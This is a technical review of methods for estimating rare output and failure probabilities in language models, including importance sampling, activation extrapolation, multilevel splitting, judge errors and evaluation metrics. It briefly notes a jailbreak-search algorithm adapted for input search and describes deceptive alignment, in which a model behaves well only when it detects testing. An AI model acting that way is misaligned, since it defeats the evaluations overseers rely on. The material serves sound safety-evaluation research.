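The experiment used three models, which had one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. It used eight input distributions that drew their random tokens independently of one another, so the inputs had a realistic vocabulary but no grammar. One distribution gave strings of English words, another gave hexadecimal characters, and a third filled the gaps in a list of the form "A for", "R for", "C for" with random words that start with the right letter.

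To get reference rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, repeated sampling has a 48% chance of producing a token at least once if its rate is 1 in 100,000, but only a 6% chance if its rate is 1 in a million.

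### Searching for triggering inputs

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the input. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that favours inputs likely to produce the target token, and weight each one by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the original input distribution.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how often each token appears at each position. To choose the changes, it uses the gradient of the target's logit, which gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would rise or fall if another token took a given place in the input. One backward pass through the model gives these estimates for every token at every position. The procedure is:

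1. Start with $q$ equal to the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs from $q$, run the model on them, and record the importance weight of each input that triggers the target token.
3. Average the gradients to get a score $s_i(v)$ for each token $v$ at each position $i$, and blend it with the scores from earlier batches.
4. Make the new $q_i(v)$ proportional to $p_i(v)\, e^{s_i(v)/T}$, where $T$ is a setting that controls the strength of the change.
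5. Repeat for 256 batches, then add up the recorded weights and divide by the total number of inputs.

At $T = 1$, scoring three points higher than another token multiplies a token's probability relative to that other token by about 20. The method's weakness is that it treats each position separately. If the target has the highest logit only when the last two input tokens are the same, no single token raises the target's logit much, so the scores are of little use for finding such inputs.

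Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) favours whole inputs instead:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

A program can't draw from this distribution directly, so it builds a Markov chain of inputs. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for jailbreak prompts. The program runs the chain for a while before recording any inputs, so that the starting point matters less.

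The importance weight of an input is then $Z e^{-M_t(x)/T}$, where $Z$ is an unknown constant. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inverse of this weight.) The program estimates $Z$ from the same inputs, which turns the estimate into a weighted share:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{triggering } x} e^{-M_t(x)/T}}{\sum_{\text{all } x} e^{-M_t(x)/T}}$$

Because $Z$ is an estimate, this share is only approximately unbiased. Both ITGIS and MHIS return zero if none of the inputs they draw triggers the target token.

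### Estimating a rate without finding a trigger

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its activations, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target token.

A simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each sampled input and fits a bell curve to these gaps. If the average gap is 10 points and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap is at least five standard deviations smaller than average. This happens on about 1 in 3.5 million inputs if the gaps follow a bell curve. The real gaps may not follow one that far from the average, and the sampled inputs provide almost no evidence about whether they do.

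Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. Just before the output, the model holds 512 activations, and a fixed table of weights converts them into logits. The target token therefore wins exactly when the list of activations falls in a certain region $S$. The steps are:

1. Run $n$ ordinary inputs and record the activations for each.
2. Whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
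3. Find the point in $S$ closest to the average activation, and take the direction from the average to that point.
4. Split each recorded list into a part $a$ along this direction and a remainder $b$.
5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations that fall in $S$.

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the real inputs used to compute the reference rates. For each $b$, the values of $a$ that put the combination in $S$ form a single interval, so the program can sort the $a$ values and look up how many fall inside instead of checking every combination.

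Suppose the model outputs the target token only if $a$ and $b$ are both large. Among 1,000 inputs, ten have a large $a$ and ten others have a large $b$, so none triggers the token. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives a million combinations, of which 10 × 10 = 100 trigger it, for an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. This estimate is good if $a$ and $b$ are independent. But if whatever makes $a$ large also prevents $b$ from being large, the true rate is zero. Dependence can remain even after whitening, which removes only correlation.

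The saving also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. Wu and Hilton work through an example in which $a$ and $b$ are independent and follow the same bell curve, and the target token has a rate of $p$:

| Condition for the target token | Samples needed for a positive estimate | At a rate of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ has to be large | $p^{-1}$ | 100 million |
| $a + b$ has to be large | $p^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
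| $a + 2b$ has to be large | $p^{-5/9}$ | 28,000 |

Since $a$ covers one dimension and $b$ covers the other 511, $b$ would have nearly all the influence for most choices of direction. Wu and Hilton chose their direction to give $a$ as large a share of the influence as possible.

### Results on small models

The experiment needed a score that treats errors alike across rates from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. For a true rate $r$ and an estimate $\hat r$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura-Saito loss:

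$$D(r, \hat r) = \frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated rate to the true rate, and it is zero when the two are equal. Underestimating by a given factor produces a larger loss than overestimating by the same factor. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

Wu and Hilton passed every estimate $x$ through a formula $ax^c + b$, with constants fitted to the reference rates, because an estimate of zero would make the loss infinite. They fitted the formula separately for each method and input distribution, and scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. They used the best single constant estimate as a stand-in for repeated sampling, which would nearly always return zero.

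The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The last column converts the paper's other measure, the squared error of the logarithm, into the factor by which an estimate is typically off.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 times |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 times |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 times |
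| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 times |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 times |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and the bell curve barely beat a constant. The ranking held for the four distributions that Wu and Hilton had set aside until the methods were final. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. On the list of letters and words, for example, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the four-layer model, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS.

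When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the importance sampling methods, so the remaining error must come mainly from the independence assumption. However, QLD needs less compute when there are many targets, because it can reuse the same 65,536 runs for all 256 tokens, while ITGIS and MHIS need new runs for each one.

The experiment estimates the probability of a single output token, but real failures usually take many tokens, and operators could simply block a single dangerous one. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal test can be broader than the term suggests. For instance, it could check whether GPT-4 answers "YES" when asked if the model's code contains a bug. The experiment also uses inputs made of independent tokens, while users don't type random strings. ITGIS requires independent tokens, but according to the Alignment Research Center's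 *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, QLD and GLD could run unchanged on any source of inputs, which would include a log of real prompts.

### The case for methods that need no trigger

Wu and Hilton want better versions of activation extrapolation, even though importance sampling outperformed it. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input with a chosen fingerprint is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that fingerprint's probability as zero. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

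Both researchers did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent AI systems from acting against human interests. The Center's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. A tester may never produce an input that such a model treats as real use. The Center proposes an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. An estimator that doesn't need to find a triggering input could then detect that the model would cause a catastrophe on some of these inputs.

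Developers could also use the estimate in training. If it changes smoothly with the model's weights, they can adjust the weights to reduce it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, the standard practice of finding inputs that cause failures and training on them. A method that works without such inputs might reduce failures that nobody has found.

One objection is that a trained model isn't a hash function, so treating its internal quantities as random works only if training hasn't arranged them in ways the estimator doesn't account for. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer in one layer, computes it again in a later layer, and fails if the two results differ. The network never fails, but an estimator that models one layer at a time, without detecting that the two calculations are the same, would treat the results as independent fair coin tosses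 and estimate a failure rate of one half.

No fast method can avoid all such mistakes. A network can represent any logical formula, and computer scientists believe that even roughly counting the inputs that satisfy a formula is infeasible in general. A fast method can therefore give at best a good guess, without a guarantee. Training a model to lower that guess may also exploit the estimator's errors and leave the true rate unchanged.

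With the very broad input distribution, accidental failures on nonsense inputs could easily outweigh, in total probability, a deliberate failure on a few realistic ones. If the distribution covers all strings of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262 and all are equally likely, each string has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model couldn't meet the definition by accident.

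When importance sampling finds a trigger, it gives an investigator evidence that anyone with the weights can check by running the model on that input. An estimate of 10⁻¹² from activation extrapolation comes with no example and is too small to check by sampling. After an incident, the investigator already has at least one triggering input and can search near it, so methods that don't produce triggers would be most useful for kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

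### Networks with random weights

The Alignment Research Center has since focused its research on outperforming random sampling, a goal explained in its *Competing with sampling*. The goal is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The average-case version, given in the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, holds that for any network architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random instances of that architecture. A mechanistic estimator works from the network's structure instead of from observed outputs.

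The most developed result so far comes from Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (Hilton's earlier co-author is Gabriel Wu.) Wilson Wu's team estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights when the inputs follow a bell curve. An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

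We can compute the average output of a single ReLU without sampling. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, the average is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

In a network with several layers, the activations no longer follow exact bell curves. The team therefore uses cumulant propagation, which describes the activations at each layer by numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The program starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer through to the output. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

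Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in a network with $n$ activations per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers and 256 activations per layer, the method outperformed sampling across a wide range of computation, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth as much computation.

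The advantage was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ to within 30%, using about as much computation as $N$ samples. If $N$ were a million, such a probability would be 1 in 100 million, and sampling would have only a 1% chance of seeing the event.

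These methods don't work on a real language model yet. These networks don't process text, and they have no attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to each other. The error also grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $K$ the highest order of cumulant. With $K = 3$, increasing the layers from 4 to 32 would raise this limit 512-fold. Even on the small networks, the algorithms often run slower than sampling because the team hasn't optimised them for the hardware.

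The biggest obstacle is training. In a random network, the departures from a bell curve are small and follow a known pattern, but training can make particular high-order departures important, and the algorithm has no way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center suggests giving the algorithm extra "advice" that a program would update at each training step. This would help a developer more than an outside investigator, who may have only the finished weights.

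### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* returns to Wu and Hilton's models and tokens with a method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It applies splitting to the 512 activations near the end of the model. Activations are ordinary numbers, so a program can change them by small amounts, which it can't do with the words of an input. The procedure is:

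1. Run 65,536 ordinary inputs, whiten their activations and fit a smooth distribution to them.
2. Start with 2,000 of these lists of activations, and score each by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit.
3. Keep the top 40% and copy them at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Make 900 small random changes to each copy. The program rejects any change that drops the score below the threshold, and otherwise accepts changes at a rate that keeps the activations in line with the fitted distribution.
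5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches zero, where the target token wins, and multiply the shares that passed at each stage.

Estimating a rate of 1 in 100 million takes about 20 stages, since $0.4^{20}$ is about $10^{-8}$. The method doesn't need to find a triggering input, and unlike QLD, it doesn't combine parts from different inputs.

However, even a perfect run would give the token's rate under the fitted distribution, which can differ from its rate under the real one. The fit uses a Student-t distribution for each whitened activation. This resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more common, and a setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much more. The researchers varied this setting for 12 tokens on the hexadecimal inputs and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low:

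| Degrees of freedom | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| 3 (most extreme values) | 0% |
| 5 (used in the main tests) | 8% |
| 10 | 50% |
| Bell curve | 92% |

The result can depend heavily on an assumption about activations so extreme that the 65,536 ordinary inputs may include few or no examples of them. The setting made little difference on two other input distributions. The fitted distribution also treats the 512 whitened activations as independent. Allowing them to take extreme values together eliminated the remaining 8% of very low estimates. Another problem, which QLD shares, is that a list of activations may trigger the token even though no input could produce it.

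Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal this bias, so an investigator could easily mistake consistent results for accurate ones. In a test with five runs per token, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.3. The errors varied far more between tokens, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1, or factors of 5 to more than 1,000.

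### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Wu and Hilton's fitted formula $ax^c + b$ uses the true rates, which an investigator doesn't have. It also corrects any method that is consistently too high or too low, and it replaces zeros with a sensible constant. Their scores therefore measure how well a method would do after calibration. To score raw estimates, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. With $r$ again as the true rate and $\hat r$ as the estimate, the loss for one token is

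$$B(r, \hat r) = r^{\alpha - 2} \int_r^{\hat r} \frac{t - r}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, with $\varepsilon$ close to zero, an estimate ten times too high gives the same loss as one ten times too low. At $\alpha = 2$, the formula becomes the Itakura-Saito loss.

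| Size of error | $\alpha = 1.5$, too high or too low | $\alpha = 2$, too high | $\alpha = 2$, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 times | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 times | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

At $\alpha = 2$, a single estimate that is 1,000 times too low costs as much as about 170 estimates that are 1,000 times too high. The average losses over the eight input distributions show the effect:

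| Loss and model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.5$, 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| $\alpha = 2$, 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| $\alpha = 2$, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| $\alpha = 2$, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

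GA-AMLS has the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although it barely beats QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more heavily ($\alpha = 2$), QLD has the lowest loss on all three models because it tends to estimate too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but occasionally far too low. An auditor who mainly fears missing a dangerous failure might therefore prefer QLD, while one who needs to limit false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS.

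Importance sampling drops from first place in Wu and Hilton's ranking to last, mostly because it often returns an estimate of zero. The penalty for a zero depends on $\varepsilon$, which the researchers chose. At the value they used with $\alpha = 1.5$, a zero for a token with a true rate of 1 in 10 million gives a loss of about 330, and a larger $\varepsilon$ would make that loss much smaller. The choice of $\varepsilon$ hardly affects the order of QLD and GA-AMLS. The researchers also fixed an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results, so Wu and Hilton's comparison may have somewhat underrated QLD.

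GA-AMLS's lead is less secure than the table suggests. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so its reference rate has a typical error of 48%. After the researchers removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$. It kept its advantage on rare tokens with more reliable reference rates, but QLD did better on the most common tokens in the two larger models. GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token.

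A more basic weakness of all these raw estimates is that any one of them could be enormously wrong, and nothing in the estimate itself would show it. Every target token had a rate between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, so a guess of 1 in 10 million for all of them would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss from that guess would be at most 16.2 per token, which is lower than every method's average. An investigator couldn't rely on such a guess, because they wouldn't know the range of possible rates, but the comparison suggests that a few enormous errors dominate the methods' averages.

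## Checking whether a rare-failure estimate can be relied on

A rare-failure estimate can be badly wrong if the judge misclassified some outputs or the samples left out an important kind of failure. The estimate may look normal in either case, so an investigator has to check for each problem separately.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs and misses a share $m$ of failures. If the true failure rate is $Q$, the measured rate is

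$$Q_{\text{measured}} = Q\,(1-m) + (1-Q)\,f$$

If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and a judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, the judge will flag about 1,010 out of a million ordinary outputs, and only ten of those will be failures. The measured rate will be 0.00101, about a hundred times too high.

Subtracting the judge's false alarm rate doesn't solve this. Someone who labelled 100,000 harmless outputs would find about 100 false alarms, give or take ten. The false alarm rate would then be uncertain by 0.0001, which is ten times the failure rate. It works better to have people read the flagged outputs and count only the failures they confirm. Here they would read 1,010 outputs instead of a million.

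Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates how often the target model writes something that the judge flags. A single false alarm can also distort the estimate far more. Suppose a proposal model fails 30% of the time, and each of its failures has an importance weight of 0.000033. Its harmless outputs then have weights of about 1.43, so one wrongly flagged refusal counts as much as 43,000 failures. In a run of 500 samples, that false alarm would add 0.0029 to the estimate, nearly 300 times the true rate, and about 30% of runs would contain at least one false alarm.

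Investigators should therefore check the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. If there are too many to read, they can draw flagged outputs at random in proportion to their weights and multiply the estimate by the share they confirm. They should also check outputs before tuning the proposal model, because the search that Angell and colleagues use learns from flagged outputs. In this example, 99% of the flagged probability comes from false alarms, so the search would favour harmless text that the judge wrongly flags.

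Missed failures make the estimate too low, by an amount that depends on their weights. In the earlier example, stories made up 90% of the target model's failures but only about one in 3,000 of the proposal model's. A judge that missed all of these stories would catch over 99.9% of the proposal model's failures but only 10% of the target model's.

Finding failures that the judge missed means reading outputs it passed, which is easier with a proposal model. If the proposal model fails 30% of the time and the judge misses a tenth of those failures, about 4% of the passed outputs are failures, so reading 200 would turn up about eight. In ordinary outputs with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in a million would be a missed failure.

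Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges based on language models make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might cause harm in ways these judges don't detect. For harmful requests, they instruct their judge to imagine being a malicious user and grade how much the answer helps. A warning about legality doesn't count as a refusal if useful information follows. One answer about fake passports began with such a warning and scored 0.75, the lowest score that counts as harmful. Liu and colleagues used the same judge but set the threshold at 0.5 for most requests, so the two teams' failure rates aren't directly comparable.

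### Changing the definition afterwards

After an incident, people may decide that the definition of failure was too narrow. Re-judging stored samples takes little compute, but a proposal model built for the old definition may have produced almost none of the failures that the new definition adds.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how well the old samples can work. Let $\rho$ be the share of the new failure rate that comes from newly added failures, and $\eta$ the probability that the old proposal model writes one of them. With $N$ samples, the squared relative error is on average at least

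$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\eta} - 1\right)$$

Suppose half of the new rate comes from added failures and the investigator has 1,000 stored samples. If the proposal model writes an added failure once in 1,000 outputs, the relative error is at least 50%. If it does so once in 100,000 outputs, the error is at least 500%. A proposal model that is ideal for the old definition never writes added failures, so its samples can't give an unbiased estimate for the new one. Mixing in the target model, as Angell and colleagues do, makes an unbiased estimate possible, but the error can still be very large.

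Liu and colleagues tested this with stories about a rhinoceros generated by TinyStories-33M. They set up each method to estimate how often the toxicity score reached 5, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. The table gives the average estimates in failures per million stories.

| Method | Threshold 5 | Threshold 4.5 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference from about a million ordinary samples | 44 | 66 | 122 | 289 |
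| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 47 | 55 | 77 | 113 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 45 | 53 | 78 | 121 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by score | 44 | 70 | 118 | 330 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by activations, then score | 42 | 68 | 121 | 285 |

At a threshold of 3, about 85% of the failures fell outside the original definition. The two methods with proposal models found only about 30% of this added probability. Weighted Ensemble, which splits and merges partial outputs from the target model, stayed close to the reference.

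The new failures in this test were milder versions of the old ones, so grouping by toxicity still helped. If the new definition instead covered leaks of private addresses, Weighted Ensemble would still be unbiased, but a leak in a story that the program had treated as unpromising could have a very large weight. The test also didn't include building a new proposal model for the other methods, which an investigator who still had the language model's weights could do.

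An investigator who may want to re-judge the outputs later has to store all of them with their weights, including those the judge passed. Narrowing the definition of failure is safer, because the stored samples already include the failures that remain, though there may be few of them.

### Warning signs in the samples

Several checks can show that an estimate is unstable, but most of them use only the outputs that the method happened to produce.

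| Check | What it can reveal | Can it reveal a kind of failure that the proposal model never produces? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across independent runs | Chance variation | No |
| Effective sample size among failures | A few outputs dominate the estimate | No |
| Share of runs that return zero | The method often finds no failures | Only if it finds no other kind either |
| Largest single weight, as a share of the total | The estimate depends on one output | No |
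| Agreement with a method that makes different assumptions | One method misses something that the other finds | Sometimes |
| Ordinary samples from the target model | The estimate is far too low | Yes, if the failure is common enough to turn up |

Independent runs should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for a proposal model. If every run uses the same proposal model, the spread in their estimates reflects only the randomness of sampling from it. A new search may also find a different kind of failure, which would make the estimates disagree.

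Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an estimate is right if the methods share a weakness. For example, an investigator might use an abliterated model both as the proposal for importance sampling and as the unsafe end of a fitted line. If that model never fails by writing a story, both methods will miss failures of that kind and may still agree closely. Disagreement is more informative. In one of the coding tests by Reichherzer and colleagues, the fitted line gave an estimate about 100 times higher than importance sampling did, and the higher estimate was nearly right.

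Ordinary samples give an upper limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on any proposal model. If 30,000 samples contain no failures, the true rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. An importance sampling estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 is then probably no more than about 100 times too low.

Investigators can also average the importance weights of all the outputs, harmless ones included. The average should be close to 1, because

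$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_x p(x) = 1$$

If the average is clearly different from 1, the program may have scored the wrong tokens or used the wrong temperature. But this check can't detect that a kind of failure with a probability of 0.0001 is missing, because leaving it out changes the average by only 0.0001.

### Three methods on one prompt

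Liu and colleagues ran the three methods on the story about a girl and a cabinet, where the reference failure rate is 0.0000124. Each run used 14,336 samples, including any used to build a proposal model. The top row shows the results expected from repeated sampling, calculated with simple arithmetic.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
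| Repeated sampling (calculated) | 0.0000124 | 0.000029 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.0000137 | 0.000043 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 0.0000167 | 0.000037 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4 activations, then score | 0.0000129 | 0.000020 | 2.9% |

Estimates from single runs varied by more than the failure rate itself with every method. The two methods with proposal models had a higher standard deviation than repeated sampling would have had. They may still be more useful for a single run, because repeated sampling with 14,336 stories can only give zero or an estimate at least 5.6 times too high.

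The paper's headline errors are much smaller, at 4.2% for this version of Weighted Ensemble, 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 34.7% for importance sampling. Each is the error of an average over 40 runs, which together used about 570,000 samples, more than half as many as the reference. Judging by the spread between runs, these averages should typically be off by about 25%, 55% and 47%, respectively. The reference is also based on only about 13 failures, so the differences between the methods' errors could easily be due to chance.

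Effective sample size did not show that the estimates were unreliable. It was between 730 and 755 for all three methods, which would imply a relative error of about 4% if the failures were independent, but the spread between single runs was 160% to 350% of the true rate. In Weighted Ensemble, many of the final stories continue the same few openings, and the formula treats them as independent.

Random grouping had the highest effective sample size in the comparison, 4,085, yet it returned zero in 91.2% of runs. That sample size can't cover failures alone, because random grouping produced only about 14 failures per run on average. It probably covers all the outputs, which would make it useless for judging the failure rate.

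The results also varied widely between settings. On another prompt, the average estimate from Weighted Ensemble was 10% off with 12 groups but 91% off with 16. Resampling every two tokens instead of every four made it 67% off, and using 12,048 samples instead of 14,336 made it 96% off. Weighted Ensemble is unbiased for any grouping, so if the code is correct, these large errors come from chance, and averaging 40 runs evidently wasn't enough to remove them. An investigator without a reference rate couldn't tell which settings had worked well.

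### The test on Llama-3.1-8B

The same team compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. The table gives the average estimate and the standard deviation across runs. The last column gives the calculated standard deviation of repeated sampling with the same number of samples.

| Request | Rate in 10,000 ordinary answers | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | Spread of repeated sampling |
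|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convince children that screens cause cancer | 2.59% | 1.18% ± 0.54 | 1.79% ± 0.63 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Stop people of a certain race from voting | 3.79% | 0.79% ± 0.42 | 2.13% ± 0.72 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| Get high on over-the-counter drugs | 0.25% | 0% ± 0 | 0.57% ± 0.13 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

Weighted Ensemble had the most accurate average on all three requests. It also did best on the other nine requests in the comparison, which covered six kinds of harm and two models. But these failures aren't very rare, and repeated sampling would have been right on average, with about the same spread or less on the first two requests.

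Liu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and their importance sampling baseline doesn't seem to have worked properly. The proposal model is supposed to fail more often than the target model, but the steered model they used as the proposal failed less often. It failed in 2.34% of outputs on the screen request, compared with 2.59% for the target model, and in 1.88% on the voting request, compared with 3.79%. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well-tuned importance sampling would perform.

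The sampling budget also put that method at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues ran its official code with default settings and used 768 of the 1,024 samples to build the proposal model, which left 256 for the estimate. Angell and colleagues shared one proposal model among all 313 of their requests, so they did much less tuning per request.

### What the efficiency claims measure

Researchers have claimed that their methods are about 2, 10 to 20, 30 and more than 800 times as efficient as repeated sampling. These figures come from different comparisons, so readers can't use them to rank the methods.

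| Claimed saving | Source | What the comparison measures | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 times | Angell and colleagues | Samples needed to roughly match estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers | Down to about 1 in 10,000, without requests that had no counted failures |
| Up to 30 times | Pernice and Aranguri | Runs needed to rank prompts equally well | Prompts with no failures in 100 runs |
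| About 2 times | Liu and colleagues | Samples needed for the same variance | About 1 in 80,000, on one prompt |
| Over 800 times on average | Yang and colleagues | Efficiency per unit of computing, including training the proposal model | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion |

The range of 10 to 20 comes from comparing 10,000 ordinary answers with 1,000 or 500 importance samples. It doesn't mean that repeated sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many samples to reach the same error. The 30-fold saving applies only to ranking prompts.

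Whether researchers count the tuning samples can change the result just as much. In the test with the cabinet story, importance sampling used 10,240 samples for tuning and 4,096 for the estimate. It was about 2.2 times as efficient as repeated sampling if we count only the 4,096, slightly better than the best Weighted Ensemble result, but only 0.6 times as efficient if we count all 14,336. The 2.2 figure is closer to correct for someone who can reuse one proposal model on hundreds of requests, and the 0.6 figure for someone investigating a single incident.

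Savings also tend to grow as failures get rarer. If a method needs the same number of samples at any failure rate, a twofold saving at 1 in 100,000 becomes a 2,000-fold saving at 1 in 100 million, because repeated sampling needs 1,000 times as many samples at the lower rate. The average saving over many events can also be misleading. If the saving is tenfold for nine events and 8,000-fold for one, the average is about 800-fold.

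The number of samples alone doesn't determine how long a method takes to run. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same number of samples and the same kind of graphics card, Weighted Ensemble took 90 minutes, twisted sequential Monte Carlo took 109 and importance sampling took 176. Using fewer samples saves more money when judging outputs is expensive, for example when people have to read every one.

### Tests with a known failure rate

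The clearest test would use a model with a planted failure whose rate the testers know. No such test of these methods seems to have been published, but it wouldn't be hard to build. A program could answer with a safe model almost every time, and with an unsafe copy once in 100,000 replies. If the safe model never produces the failure and the unsafe copy produces it in 40% of replies, the true rate is 4 in a million. The combined system still gives every reply an exact probability:

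$$p(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{safe}}(x) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{unsafe}}(x)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001 here. The testers could keep $\varepsilon$ secret from the people making the estimate. They could also plant two kinds of failure, to find out whether a method misses one. A good result would still be only partial evidence, since planted failures may be easier to find than the ones that training leaves behind.

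The closest existing test is by Yang and colleagues, who used more than 300 events with independently estimated reference rates. Some events required particular words or combinations of words, which a program can check without a fallible judge. Others depended on a score. The team also ran Dorman and colleagues' Markov chain method, which found no examples of events with verified rates below about 1 in 100,000. Researchers were again testing a rival's method, but the reference rates make the failure clear.

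A few huge errors can dominate the mean squared error, and a limited set of runs may not include any of them. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of runs stay within. In the example with stories, this measure would show a tenfold error, where the usual formula gave 7%. But it leaves out the worst 5% of runs, which in that example overestimate by a factor of 18 or more. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* showed for two methods that work on a model's activations.

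### What a report should state

For others to recompute a failure rate, a report needs to give:

- **The rate and its conditions.** This means the exact context or set of inputs, the version of the weights, the number format and the sampling settings. The report should also state whether the figure covers the model alone or the product with its filters.
- **The definition of failure.** Readers need the judge's version, instructions and threshold, how many flagged outputs people checked, how they chose them and how many they confirmed. The same goes for outputs that the judge passed.
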